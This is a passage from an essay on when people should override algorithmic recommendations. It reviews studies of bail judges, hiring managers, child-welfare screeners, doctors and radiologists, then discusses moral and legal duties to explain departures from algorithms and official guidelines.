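The division into two groups is rough because the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to show reliably who beat the algorithm, a problem that any court wanting to score its judges would also face. The "better" group therefore contains every judge whose probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%, and some of them probably did do worse. Judges do seem to differ in skill, however. Angelova and colleagues found a correlation of 0.64 between judges' performance in the earlier half of the cases and their performance in the later half.

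### Managers who hired against a test

Employers have a similar problem with missing outcomes. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) approached it by comparing managers with one another. It covered 15 firms hiring for simple service work, similar to data entry or answering calls. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they liked.

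The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one was not hired. Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, even after the researchers allowed for the ratings of everyone who had applied. If managers made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those who made more of them should have hired better workers.

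Length of stay matters to these firms because workers spent several weeks in paid training and the median worker left after 99 days. Hoffman and colleagues had hourly output data for about a quarter of the workers and found no sign that managers were accepting shorter stays in return for better work.

The researchers could see who applied and who started work, but not who received an offer, which weakens the comparison. If a green applicant turned the job down and the manager then hired a yellow one, the hire looked like an exception. An unpleasant workplace might cause both more refusals and shorter stays, without any bad judgement by the manager. Hoffman and colleagues tried to limit this problem with statistical controls, but without data on offers they couldn't rule it out. The comparison also can't show that any particular exception was a mistake, since a manager who makes many bad exceptions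 can still make some good ones.

### Child-welfare staff who saw faulty scores

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports more encouraging results for overrides. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, people call a hotline to report suspected child abuse or neglect, and call workers decide which reports to investigate. From August 2016, the workers used a tool that searched government records and gave each report a score from 1 to 20. For the highest-risk cases, workers needed a supervisor's approval to decide against investigating.

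Some of the scores were wrong because a fault made the county's database return zeros for some records, so the tool could treat part of a family's history as blank. The county noticed the fault only some time after introducing the tool. The researchers later recalculated the scores, which let them compare the scores workers had seen with the correct ones.

Workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They didn't know about the fault, but they had heard the call and could look up many of the same records themselves.

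In this study, a score was "wrong" if it differed from the recalculated score, and most errors were small. Staff partly corrected for a malfunction, which is valuable, but the study doesn't show whether their overrides protected children or whether the same workers also rejected correct scores for bad reasons.

This helps explain why the studies seem to disagree. A bail judge who overrides an algorithm that works as intended has to predict better than it does, while a call worker who sees a low score beside a long family history only has to notice that something is missing. The faulty score is closer to Meehl's broken leg, where one fact is enough to set the prediction aside. Call workers had also heard from someone who knew the family, while the bail judges mostly worked from a report. The judges might well have caught a database fault, and the call workers might well have done badly if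 De-Arteaga and colleagues had tested them on outcomes.

Studies of doctors are mixed as well. Angelova and colleagues cite research in which most departures from guidelines on atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, seemed unjustified. They also cite evidence that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they know more.

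### Swapping decisions between similar patients

A person can predict worse than an algorithm and still know something useful. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, illustrate this with an outcome that depends on two things and some chance:

outcome = X + U + chance

The algorithm measures X exactly but has no access to U. The expert sees both but notices only whether each is high or low. The algorithm may well be more accurate because it uses X so much better, but the expert's judgement contains information about U that no algorithm could get from X alone. Replacing the expert would lose that information, and comparing their accuracy would never reveal the loss.

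Alur and colleagues designed a test to detect it, which works like this:

1. Find pairs of cases that are identical, or nearly so, in everything the algorithm can see.
2. Count how many of the human decisions in these pairs were wrong.
3. For each pair, toss a coin, and on heads swap the two human decisions. Count the errors again.
4. Repeat the third step many times, and see how often the shuffled decisions do as well as the real ones.

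Suppose two patients look the same to the algorithm. A doctor admits the first and sends the second home, and only the first turns out to be seriously ill. Swapping the two decisions would make both wrong. If only the second had been seriously ill, swapping would have made both right. When the doctor treats both patients alike, or both have the same outcome, swapping doesn't change the number of errors. A doctor with no extra information should have about as many pairs where swapping adds errors as pairs where it removes them, so an excess of pairs where it adds errors is evidence that she had information the algorithm lacked.

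Alur and colleagues tested this on 3,617 patients who came to three US emergency departments with bleeding in the gut. The algorithm was the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which adds up points for measures such as blood pressure and haemoglobin. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge as wrong if the patient died or came back to the hospital within 30 days.

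On accuracy alone, the doctors did not look impressive:

| Who gets admitted | Share of patients admitted | Patients with a bad outcome who were admitted | Other patients sent home | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors decide | 86% | 99% | 24% | 55% |
| Everyone scoring above 1 | 80% | 98% | 33% | 60% |
| Everyone scoring above 2 | 73% | 97% | 43% | 66% |
| Everyone scoring above 7 | 40% | 73% | 84% | 79% |

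If the doctors had admitted only patients with a score above 2, they would have caught almost as many serious cases as they did and sent home many more of the patients who didn't need to stay. A hospital looking only at this table might decide to admit patients by score alone.

The swap test gave a different result. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the doctors' decisions would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in two. If the doctors had been guessing, the numbers would have been about 22 each. The doctors were evidently using information that the score leaves out. One possibility is whether a patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. Doctors can ask patients about this, even though the hospital's records may not include it.

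The test doesn't require anyone to state their reasons. Doctors who could say only that a patient "looked ill" would pass it if their impressions were good enough, so it can detect private information and tacit knowledge that isn't recorded in the file. But it evaluates decisions only as a set, so the family of the man with the missed bleed couldn't learn from it whether the radiologist had a good reason that night.

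The test can also mislead when the decision affects the outcome. Alur and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in general, and it may have mattered in the emergency departments. An admitted patient has more opportunity to receive an urgent procedure, which the study counts as a bad outcome and therefore as proof that the admission was right. This problem is smaller because a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decided on the procedure, and because the study also counted patients who came back within 30 days. The effect seems unlikely to explain the whole result of 42 pairs against two.

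### Advisers who change the outcome

In some jobs, decisions are meant to change the outcome. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) adapted the swap test to college advisers at Georgia State University. The university was one of 11 institutions in a randomised trial in which software flagged students at risk of doing badly, and specially trained advisers met them and decided how to help. Georgia State was the only institution where the programme had a significant benefit. Students in the programme there earned better grades and were more likely to graduate, which raises the question of what the advisers contributed.

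Five advisers logged 5,269 meetings. For each meeting, they ticked what they had done on a list of 20 actions, such as correcting a student's timetable or suggesting career counselling. They also wrote 1,888 comments. The software flagged students and left the choice of help to the adviser, so these actions weren't overrides, but the question is still whether people add something that software lacks.

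One adviser learned that a student had a medical condition that made it hard to walk far, and arranged a timetable with classrooms close together. Schechtman and colleagues would call this expertly targeted because the action helped, the adviser chose it because of something the software didn't know, and it helped this student more than it would have helped others.

They prove that figures on actions and outcomes alone can never establish all of this. If students who receive timetable advice are more likely to return the next term, the advice may have helped them, or students who already planned to return may have been the ones who asked for it. Both explanations can produce exactly the same numbers.

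The figures can show whether an action and an outcome are still related among students who look alike to the software. Expertise would produce such a relationship unless two effects cancelled out exactly, which is unlikely. Finding the relationship does not prove expertise, however, because several other things can also produce it.

Five of the 20 actions met the condition. Developing a degree plan was associated with high grades, and recommending a timetable was associated with returning the next term. Scheduling an appointment, correcting a timetable and discussing problems with progress towards a degree were associated with lower grades. The advice may have done harm, but advisers may simply have spotted students who were likely to do badly.

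The comments help to choose between these explanations. Advisers wrote about students' money problems, family circumstances and career plans, which supports the idea that they were acting on information the software didn't have. Written reasons can therefore help answer a question that statistics leave open, although these comments were optional and advisers may have described the meetings they were proudest of.

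Schechtman and colleagues estimate that two-thirds of the advisers' actions (5,615 of 8,385) were plausibly expert. The estimate is generous because it counts every use of the five actions, including those where the adviser may have had no special knowledge. Two of the five only just reached statistical significance. They also matched students on what the university knew at enrolment, such as school grades and test scores, so an adviser who reacted to last term's poor grades could pass the test for expertise even though software could use those grades too.

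### When no two cases match

*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) extends the test to data such as X-rays, where no two cases are identical and so exact pairs can't be matched. It uses groups of cases within which none of the available algorithms can distinguish patients who have the disease from those who don't. If a person can distinguish them, that person is adding something to the algorithms' predictions.

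They applied this to 500 chest X-rays, eight algorithms and three radiologists. The task was to detect atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung, and the majority opinion of five other radiologists served as the correct answer. Across all the X-rays, the radiologists were no better than the algorithms. But all eight algorithms gave a positive result for 148 patients, nearly 30% of the total, and among them the radiologists could partly separate the sick from the healthy.

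Alur and colleagues report the results as percentages, which correspond to 106 patients with the condition and 42 without it:

| | False alarms corrected (of 42) | Real cases dismissed (of 106) |
|---|---|---|
| **First radiologist** | 18 | 17 |
| **Second radiologist** | 20 | 29 |
| **Third radiologist** | 8 | 7 |

In this group, all three radiologists beat every algorithm by the researchers' measure, because it gives no credit for calling everyone ill. But the first and third radiologists each made only one error fewer than the algorithms, and the second made nine more. If missing a collapsed lung is much worse than a false alarm, a hospital would have done better to accept all 148 positive results, even though the radiologists' readings contained information that the algorithms' results lacked.

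These radiologists saw only the X-ray, so they had no private information, and whatever they added came from reading the same image differently. A positive result on this version of the test can therefore reflect either private information or greater skill. If the cause is private information, a hospital could feed the missing facts into the software, while an advantage in skill might disappear when a better model came out.

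### Knowledge that doesn't change the decision

In *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) explain that real expertise can have no value for a decision, because information helps someone choose an action only if it changes which action is best.

Suppose leaving a sick patient untreated costs 9 and treating a healthy one costs 1. The decision threshold is then 1/(1 + 9), so treatment is the better choice above a risk of 10%. The software puts a patient's risk at 30% and recommends treatment. A doctor examines the patient, notices something reassuring and correctly lowers the estimate to 20%. Her estimate is better than the software's, but treatment is still the right choice. If her observation had lowered the risk to 5%, it would have changed the decision:

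| Risk | Expected cost of treating | Expected cost of not treating | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **30% (software alone)** | 0.70 | 2.70 | Treat |
| **20% (after the first observation)** | 0.80 | 1.80 | Treat |
| **5% (after the second)** | 0.95 | 0.45 | Don't treat |

Shah and colleagues define boundary regret as the loss from sticking with the software's choice after learning what the person knows. It is zero at 20% and 0.50 at 5%, the difference between 0.95 and 0.45.

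They prove that the value of consulting someone equals the average boundary regret expected before that person answers. Suppose an examination will move the risk from 30% to either 5% or 55%, with equal probability. Half the time it saves 0.50, and half the time it confirms the treatment and saves nothing, so it is worth 0.25 per patient. An examination that moves the risk to either 20% or 40% is worth nothing, however accurate it is. This is a classic result about the value of information, but using it to check where human review is worthwhile is new.

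This sets a demanding standard for overrides. A doctor who withholds treatment at 20% makes the wrong decision despite being right about the patient. The friend who overrides the cinema prediction after noticing that the professor is tired makes the same mistake. A reviewer who checked only whether the doctor's reason was true would approve a bad override.

Shah and colleagues tested the idea on 500 chest X-rays with one algorithm, five radiologists and five conditions, which gave 25 combinations of radiologist and condition. They measured how much each radiologist's reading improved the algorithm's predictions and compared this with boundary regret. Then they changed only the costs of the two kinds of error.

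| Costs | Act when the risk is above | Correlation between better predictions and boundary regret | Strong disagreements with no boundary regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both errors equally bad | 1/2 | 0.48 | 11% |
| Missed disease five times worse | 1/6 | −0.05 | 28% |
| False alarm five times worse | 5/6 | −0.11 | 97% |

When the two errors were equally bad, the radiologist's reading often changed the best action, because many of the algorithm's estimates were close enough to the threshold of 1/2 for a reading to move them across it. When false alarms were five times worse than misses, the threshold was 5/6, and few estimates came near it. In 18 of the 25 combinations, the reading never changed the best action, and the correlation in the table comes from only the other seven. Even where the radiologist and the algorithm disagreed most strongly, consulting the radiologist almost never changed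 the best action.

The researchers also compared ways of choosing which X-rays to send to a radiologist when a hospital could review only one in ten. When false alarms and misses were treated as equally bad, choosing the cases with the highest expected boundary regret corrected a net 8.8 decisions per 100 X-rays, and choosing those closest to the threshold corrected 7.4. Choosing those where the radiologist was likely to add most to the prediction corrected about 4.6, not much better than the 3.9 from choosing at random. When false alarms were treated as five times as bad as misses, no method helped much.

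The corrections were frequent partly because the algorithm was often wrong. Reviewing a random half of the X-rays corrected 20 decisions in every 100, and a hospital with better software would gain less from review. The correct answer was again the majority opinion of other radiologists, so an error they all shared would have counted as correct.

The method also requires someone to decide how bad each error is. If a hospital underestimates the harm of a missed disease, the software will direct human attention away from the patients who need it. The calculation is also based on a fixed list of actions. If the hospital added a third option, such as repeating the test for anyone with a risk between 10% and 25%, the doctor's reassuring observation would change the care of the patient whose risk fell from 30% to 20%.

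## Who owes reasons when person and machine disagree

Some overrides help and others do harm, so an organisation has a practical reason to ask people to explain them. Whether people owe that explanation is a moral question. Anyone whose decision could seriously harm someone presumably owes some account of it. The dispute is over whether, when the stakes are the same, a person who overrides a recommendation owes more explanation than one who follows it.

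### Owing reasons without being at fault

Smith (2012) argues in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* that being morally responsible for something means being open, in principle, to a demand to justify it. We can ask a woman to justify a decision, a belief or even a failure to notice something, but it makes no sense to ask her to justify her height. Whether she deserves criticism is a separate question, which depends on whether she violated a moral norm.

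Smith is replying to the philosopher David Shoemaker, who treats answerability and accountability as separate kinds of responsibility. He says a person is answerable when others can assess her reasons, and accountable when she is open to sanctions, such as anger or public shaming. In one of his examples, George gives his wife Martha carnations every anniversary, although she dislikes them and keeps dropping hints. In another, he has several affairs. Shoemaker says George is answerable for the flowers and accountable for the affairs. Smith thinks he is answerable for both, and that Martha reacts more strongly to the affairs because they are worse.

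On either view, the radiologist who dismissed the flag can owe the man's family her reasons without deserving any penalty. Liability is separate from both. Smith notes that legal punishment may have its own conditions, and a hospital might have to compensate the family even if its managers had nothing to do with the reading.

People who follow recommendations are answerable too. Smith holds that a person can owe a justification even if she never consciously considered her reasons or can't remember them. A radiologist who accepts a flag at a glance has in effect judged the software reliable enough to follow, and the patient can ask her why.

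*Holding others responsible* quotes the philosopher Gary Watson, who describes responsibility as a relationship in which someone is responsible to others for something. *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* (Coeckelbergh, 2019) argues that discussions of explainable AI tend to neglect the "to others" part. They usually start from the user, who ought to understand her tool. Coeckelbergh adds that the people affected by a decision can rightly demand reasons for it. A judge who keeps someone in prison on a program's advice, and can't say why the program gave it, doesn't fully know what she is doing and can't give the prisoner the reasons he is owed. She doesn't have to explain everything that led to the decision, only what is relevant to the person asking.

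On this account, the man whose bleed was missed has a claim to reasons because the report affected him. His claim would be just as strong if the software had missed the bleed too, but his family would then ask why the radiologist relied on the software instead of why she rejected its warning.

### Why an override might need more explanation

One argument for a heavier duty starts from accuracy. If an algorithm is right more often than a person in yes-or-no decisions, it will also be right more often when the two disagree, so someone who overrides it without extra information is probably making a mistake. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) describes a stronger view held by the philosophers Bjerring and Busch. They argue that a doctor who takes evidence seriously will align her verdict with that of a superior AI, and that her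 practical know-how may at most excuse her for departing from it.

A program's average accuracy doesn't show that a particular override was wrong, because the person may have had information the program lacked. Suppose a program flags 100 spots on scans as blood and is right about 90 of them. In six of the 100 cases, an older scan shows the same spot, and five of those six spots are harmless. A radiologist who rejects only those six flags will be right five times. But a reviewer who hasn't seen the older scans has good grounds to ask why she rejected a flag, and she could answer in one line.

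Bias is another argument for requiring reasons from the person who overrides. If no reasons are recorded, a case manager who extends nursing-home stays for patients she likes leaves the same record as one who extends a stay because the patient lives on the fourth floor of a building with a broken lift. Having to give a reason makes favouritism harder to hide, although a biased person may give a respectable reason and believe it.

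Private information can limit which reasons a person may give, and to whom. The psychiatrist who kept a man in hospital because his sister reported that he was hoarding pills can't give him the full reason without exposing her. The psychiatrist could still explain the decision to a reviewer, but the patient would have to trust that the reviewer had checked it.

Another argument is that fairness requires treating like cases alike. If the software recommends sending two similar patients home on Friday and the case manager keeps one of them, she should be able to point to a difference between them. A broken lift is a good reason to treat them differently, and sending both patients home despite it would have treated unlike cases alike.

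But suppose a third patient also lives upstairs in a building with a broken lift, and the manager sends her home on Friday as the software recommended. This is the unfair decision, yet nobody would have to explain it if the duty to give reasons covered only overrides. A biased manager could then make exceptions for people she likes, give a true reason each time, and follow the software for everyone else without explanation.

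### Why following might need as much

Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, argue that agreement needs as much justification as disagreement. Two physicians can reach the same diagnosis for different reasons or by coincidence, so their agreement doesn't show that either reasoned well. A physician who treats an AI's agreement as confirmation should therefore be able to explain why that agreement counts as evidence. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality warns that clinicians may scrutinise an AI's output less thoroughly when it supports what they already suspect.

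A defender of the heavier duty on overriders can reply that a follower can cite the software's track record as a reason, which an overrider cannot. "It is right 95% of the time on scans like this, and I saw nothing unusual" is an honest reason and often a good enough one, provided she did look and somebody has tested the software on similar patients. So the follower still needs a reason, though it may be shorter.

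*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports a similar recommendation from a September 2026 opinion article by Sokol. Whether clinicians accept or reject a system's advice, they should record a reason that goes beyond the advice itself. The system's tested accuracy on similar patients would probably be an adequate reason, but the fact that the system gave the advice would not.

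Another objection to the heavier duty is that the software may give no reasons for the person to answer. In *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, Kempt and Nagel (2021) point out that a physician can argue with a colleague until one of them changes their mind or they agree to get more evidence. A diagnostic program won't respond to her reasons as reasons. She could adjust its settings until its output looked sensible to her, but then it would no longer be a check on her judgement.

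Methods that highlight which features influenced an output help somewhat, but Kempt and Nagel doubt that these methods supply reasons, because the physician has to interpret the features using her own assumptions. The highlighted features are more like extra evidence than a colleague's argument.

A person can often justify an override without knowing how the software works. If a flagged spot hasn't changed since a scan two years ago, a radiologist has good reason to dismiss the flag, whatever produced it. Justifying an override is harder when she is judging the same image the software analyzed and can say only that the spot looks like calcium. She then has to defend an impression against a number whose basis nobody can explain.

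A one-sided duty also rewards compliance. The bail judge in the earlier worked example releases defendants whose risk she puts below 25%. Suppose her court now requires a written explanation whenever she releases someone against the algorithm's recommendation, and writing it costs her 0.2, on the scale where a wrongful detention costs 1 and a wrongful release costs 3. She pays this cost whether or not the release goes wrong. Releasing a defendant with risk p then costs 3p + 0.2, and detaining him costs 1 − p, so

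threshold = (1 − 0.2) / (1 + 3) = 20%

She now detains people whose risk she puts between 20% and 25%, because explaining their release is too much trouble. If she had to write an equally demanding explanation for detaining them, the 0.2 burden of explaining would apply to both choices and her threshold would return to 25%. But "I agree with the algorithm" is quicker to write, so requiring reasons for both decisions can still favour compliance.

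Some overrides should be discouraged. The friend who predicts the professor's cinema trips would predict better if having to give reasons stopped him from making exceptions for tiredness but not for a broken leg. That benefit might outweigh the lost releases. However, the requirement burdens anyone who is short of time, including people with excellent reasons, and a careless person can meet it by writing "seemed tired" in two seconds.

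### Treating the software as a colleague

Much of the debate in medicine is about whether a doctor should treat a conflicting AI diagnosis like one from an equally competent colleague. Some philosophers think disagreement with such a peer should make us less confident, and others think we may stand by our own view.

In an example from Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens, a dermatologist diagnoses one skin disease and an algorithm another, with similar confidence. Grote and Berens ask whether she should wake her superior. The two confidence scores may not mean the same thing, and she can't find out why the algorithm's diagnosis differs from hers. They fear that she will defer to the algorithm to protect herself, because deferring gives her a justification, while standing by her own diagnosis may look like ignoring evidence if it proves wrong.

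Grote and Berens favour deference less firmly than Pozzi and colleagues suggest. Pozzi and colleagues count them as supporters because they say deferring would seem reasonable when an algorithm has learned from many experts. But Grote and Berens make this point mainly about novices, and they add that an opaque and overconfident algorithm gives the doctor no proper basis for deferring.

Kempt and Nagel propose a "rule of disagreement", under which a physician whose diagnosis conflicts with the AI's must get a second opinion from another physician. If the AI agrees with her, she doesn't need to do anything more. They compare the AI to a colleague who gives a conflicting diagnosis and dies before anyone can ask why. They say we wouldn't let the physician simply adopt that diagnosis, however good the colleague's record, because the colleague can no longer take responsibility for it. That seems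 too strict if the colleague was nearly always right, but the physician would have to defend the diagnosis as her own.

The rule depends on the physician making her diagnosis first. Otherwise, as Kempt and Nagel acknowledge in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), she could look at the AI's answer and work backwards to a matching diagnosis, avoiding both the disagreement and the second opinion. Kempt and Nagel suggest that professional ethics could prevent this, or software that responds only after she has given her diagnosis.

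Jongsma and Sand object that if agreement needs as much justification as disagreement, the rule should require a second physician in both cases. Using the AI would then take more time than it saved, which they consider a reason to reject the rule. If software and physicians differed as often as in the earlier study of chest X-rays from two centres, the original rule would require a second reader for about a fifth of scans, and extending it to cases of agreement would require one for every scan.

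Their objection doesn't show that agreements and disagreements need the same procedure. A physician may owe reasons whether or not she agrees with the machine, but a second opinion is usually more useful after a disagreement, because at least one of two conflicting diagnoses is wrong. A hospital could expect her to be able to justify every reading and still send only the disagreements to a colleague.

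Pozzi and colleagues, including Jongsma and Sand, argue that none of these approaches suits treatment decisions. They imagine a 75-year-old with a small clot in the lung and a history of bleeding in the gut. An AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners. Dr Parker would rather monitor the patient closely without treatment, because he seems stable and has told her he is afraid of bleeding, neither of which the AI has access to. Waiting for another physician could be dangerous, and that physician might suggest yet another treatment.

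Dr Parker might choose a short course of blood thinners. Pozzi and colleagues say she would then be using the recommendation without overruling it. But a short course still departs from the recommended full dose, so if the patient died of a clot, his family would ask her the same question as if she had given no treatment.

The views differ in what they ask of the physician:

| View | When physician and AI agree | When they disagree |
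|---|---|---|
| Defer to the more accurate AI | She owes no special justification | She must justify keeping her own view, but not giving it up |
| Kempt and Nagel | She need do nothing more | She must justify her view to a second physician |
| Jongsma and Sand | She must justify treating the AI's output as confirmation | She must justify her choice, whichever side she takes |
| Pozzi and colleagues | She should remember that both may be wrong | What she must explain depends on whether the dispute is about evidence, risks or values |

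Pozzi and colleagues reject any standard procedure for all disagreements. They are probably right that one rule can't settle both how to read a spot on a scan and how to treat a frightened patient. But they also criticise guidelines that let humans overrule an AI without saying when to do so, and their own approach leaves a physician with much the same uncertainty. A hospital could at least ask her which facts, risks or patient wishes led her to disagree.

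### Blaming the nearest person, or nobody

The duty to explain usually falls on whoever made the final decision, who may have had little control over what went wrong. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines this problem through several accidents involving automated systems. A human operator in a moral crumple zone absorbs the blame and protects the technological system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. The Observer's *Moral crumple zones* gives as examples the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France plane and the safety driver in a self-driving Uber.

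The radiologist who dismissed the flag only partly fits the description. She had the authority to accept it, so it is fair to ask her why she didn't. But the hospital may have set the cut-off so low that most flags were false alarms, and given her two minutes per scan. If the investigation stopped with her, nobody would have to answer for those choices.

The idea applies more clearly to some cases in which a person follows a mistaken recommendation. Suppose the software misses a bleed and she agrees with it after the few seconds her workload allows. The hospital can say that a human made the final decision, although she had little chance to decide otherwise. In the experiment, half the mock jurors still sided with the patient when the AI had also missed the bleed, so following the software is far from complete protection.

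The opposite danger is that nobody is responsible, which the philosopher Andreas Matthias called a responsibility gap. Coeckelbergh says the gap arises when a machine learns and acts on its own and people have too little control over it to be held responsible. An override hardly creates such a gap, because a person chose to reject the machine's advice. Following a mistaken recommendation can create one if the radiologist had no way to spot the mistake and the developers had no way to predict it.

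*From responsibility to reason-giving explainable artificial intelligence* argues that closing the responsibility gap often requires a human who is directly responsible for the decision and has access to an explanation of the recommendation. If a hospital provides the human but not the explanation, it may close the gap only by creating a moral crumple zone, in which a person takes the blame for a system they had little control over.

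In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control over automated systems. Their tracking condition requires the whole system, including its human users, to respond to the relevant moral reasons and the facts of the situation. Their tracing condition requires that we can trace an outcome back to at least one designer or user of the system who understood what it could do and that others might rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

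An override can make a system meet the tracking condition. If the case manager keeps the patient with the broken lift, the system has responded to a relevant fact that the software alone would have missed. If she follows the software and sends the patient home, the system has failed to respond to that fact, even though a human approved the decision. An override can also make a system fail the condition, as when a radiologist dismissed a correct flag because she wanted to go home, which was the wrong reason to respond to.

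Responsibility for an error is easier to trace to the radiologist when she overrode the software, provided she understood what its flag meant. If she followed a mistaken recommendation, her signature may not be enough to show that she was responsible. If nobody told her that the software often misses small bleeds, she didn't understand what it could do, and the investigator should look for someone who did, perhaps at the manufacturer or among the managers who bought it. If no such person exists, the system already failed the tracing condition before she opened the scan.

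### Knowing when to trust the software

Shefali Patil, Christopher Myers and a co-author made a related argument in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025. According to McCombs School of Business' *Who's to Blame When AI Makes a Medical Error?* (2025), they predict that liability will depend on whom society blames when the technology fails, and that physicians will be unrealistically expected to know when to trust AI and when to override it. Myers calls this burden "immense, almost superhuman" in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025). They warn that it could lead to burnout and even to more errors.

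Myers compares the expectation to asking pilots to design their own aircraft while flying it. The comparison is exaggerated, since a pilot's job includes recognising when an instrument has become unreliable. But pilots get training and published limits for their instruments, and a radiologist may have neither for her software. Medical Economics' *Are physicians responsible for AI errors?* (2025) reports that Patil and colleagues want healthcare organisations to provide training, feedback and support, and want legal reforms that clarify who is responsible.

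The argument is a prediction about how society will assign fault, not a measurement of how often physicians face such demands. It suggests that if nobody can always tell good recommendations from bad ones, a physician who follows or overrides a recommendation should have to show that her reason was sensible given what she knew, not that she turned out to be right.

Other people also owe part of the explanation. A radiologist can't properly say why she trusted or distrusted the software if her hospital never gave her its error rates. The hospital should have to explain why it bought the software, how it chose the cut-off and what it told her about both.

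### Explaining every decision or only the overrides

A duty to explain every consequential decision would avoid most of the problems with a one-sided duty. It would cover the patient whom the case manager wrongly sent home, and it wouldn't single out people who disagree with the software. But a radiologist who reports 1,000 X-rays a week would spend nearly three hours writing notes at ten seconds each, and would probably write little more than "agree" in most of them. Explaining only the overrides takes less time and directs attention to cases where someone may have known something the software didn't.

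Requiring reasons only for overrides saves more work the less often people disagree with the algorithm. Among the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied, such a rule would have covered about 7,100 decisions, or 19% of the total.

A rule requiring reasons only for overrides would have made judges explain about 3,300 releases, but not the roughly 2,800 detentions in which they followed the algorithm. If judges owe reasons to the people their decisions affect, it is hard to see why someone in jail should get no explanation because the judge's decision matched the algorithm's recommendation.

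The court could instead require reasons for every detention, whether or not the algorithm recommended it. That would have covered about 6,600 decisions, slightly fewer than the overrides, and everyone in jail would have received reasons. The victim of a crime by someone the judge had released still would not, though they might reasonably want them too.

This duty would also shift decisions toward the choice that needs no explanation. If having to explain a detention added a burden of 0.2 for the judge in the worked example, her threshold for detention would rise from 25% to 30%, and she would release more people. A court might accept that shift because jailing someone who hasn't been convicted needs a strong justification. A hospital would find it harder to decide which choice should require an explanation, because missing a bleed and treating one that isn't there can both harm the patient.

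## Legal duties to explain a departure

American judges must give a specific reason when they sentence outside an official range, and English public bodies need good reasons to depart from official guidance. Both rules apply to people who may reject a recommendation but must later justify doing so, though neither rule concerns AI. To compare such rules, we need to know what triggers the duty, how specific the reason must be, who reviews it, and what happens if it is missing.

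### Sentences outside the guideline range

US federal sentencing guidelines work rather like a simple algorithm. The judge scores the seriousness of the crime and the offender's criminal record, and a table converts the two scores into a range, such as 33 to 41 months in prison. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory, so a judge can sentence above or below the range.

The United States Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 3553* requires judges to state their reasons in open court for every sentence, including those within the guideline range. If that range spans more than 24 months, they must also explain why they chose a particular point in it. The duty is more demanding for a sentence above or below the range, because judges must give the specific reason in court and write it on a standard form.

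Congress added the duty to write the reason down in 2003. The reason originally went into the court's written judgment, and since 2010 it has gone on the separate form. The U.S. Sentencing Commission, which writes the guidelines, instructs judges to complete Section VI of the form whenever the sentence is outside the range (*2025 SOR Instructions*, 2025). The commission also receives a copy of the reasons, so it can see where judges keep departing from its advice.

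The statute also covers confidential reasons. A judge who relies on statements she received in private doesn't have to repeat them on the form, but she must disclose that she received and relied on them. The psychiatrist whose patient was hoarding pills could similarly record that confidential information had influenced the decision. That might not protect the patient's sister, though, if she was the only person who could have known about the pills.

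An appeals court can overturn a sentence for lack of an explanation even if the sentence might have been reasonable. According to *Where procedure meets substance*, a paper on federal sentencing appeals, the court first looks for procedural errors, such as failing to explain a sentence outside the range, and then considers whether the sentence itself was reasonable. In a ruling available on FindLaw, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, found a judge's explanation inadequate. The judge had left the relevant part of the form blank and hadn't acknowledged in court that the sentence was outside the range.

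Failing to write down a reason is less serious if the judge gave it aloud. In Goffi's case, also on FindLaw, the judge said a sentence longer than the recommended one was necessary because Goffi's offences were serious and society needed protection. The Second Circuit accepted this as a specific reason, although it would fit almost any long sentence, and faulted the judge only for leaving it out of the written order.

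Courts disagree about what should happen when a judge fails to give written reasons. Unlike most other courts, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., vacated a sentence because the written reasons were missing (Clausen, 2011). Courts also disagreed about when written reasons are required. The Eighth Circuit decided that judges didn't need to write down their reasons when they revoked probation or supervised release and imposed a sentence outside the suggested range.

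### Cogent reasons in English law

The leading English case concerns a psychiatric patient, Colonel Munjaz, whom Ashworth high-security hospital had kept in seclusion. A government code of practice under the Mental Health Act set out how often staff should review a secluded patient, but Ashworth's policy allowed less frequent reviews when seclusion lasted more than a few days. Foster, in *One Code to rule them all, one code to bind them*, points out that the case mattered beyond seclusion because it settled the legal status of the whole code.

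The House of Lords decided in 2005 that a hospital may depart from the code, but only with great care and for cogent reasons. Legal Action Group's *R (Munjaz) v Mersey Care NHS Trust* reports that Lord Bingham called the code "guidance and not instruction", but much more than advice a hospital is free to ignore. For some especially sensitive treatments, a hospital would need even stronger reasons. He said courts should examine the reasons "with the intensity which the importance and sensitivity of the subject matter requires."

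Ashworth won, with a majority of the judges accepting its argument that the code addressed psychiatric hospitals in general and didn't allow for the special problems of a high-security one. The Global Health and Human Rights Database notes that the hospital's policy contained many safeguards and that the hospital had deliberated at length before adopting it. The departure would have been unlawful without cogent reasons, however well the hospital had treated its patients.

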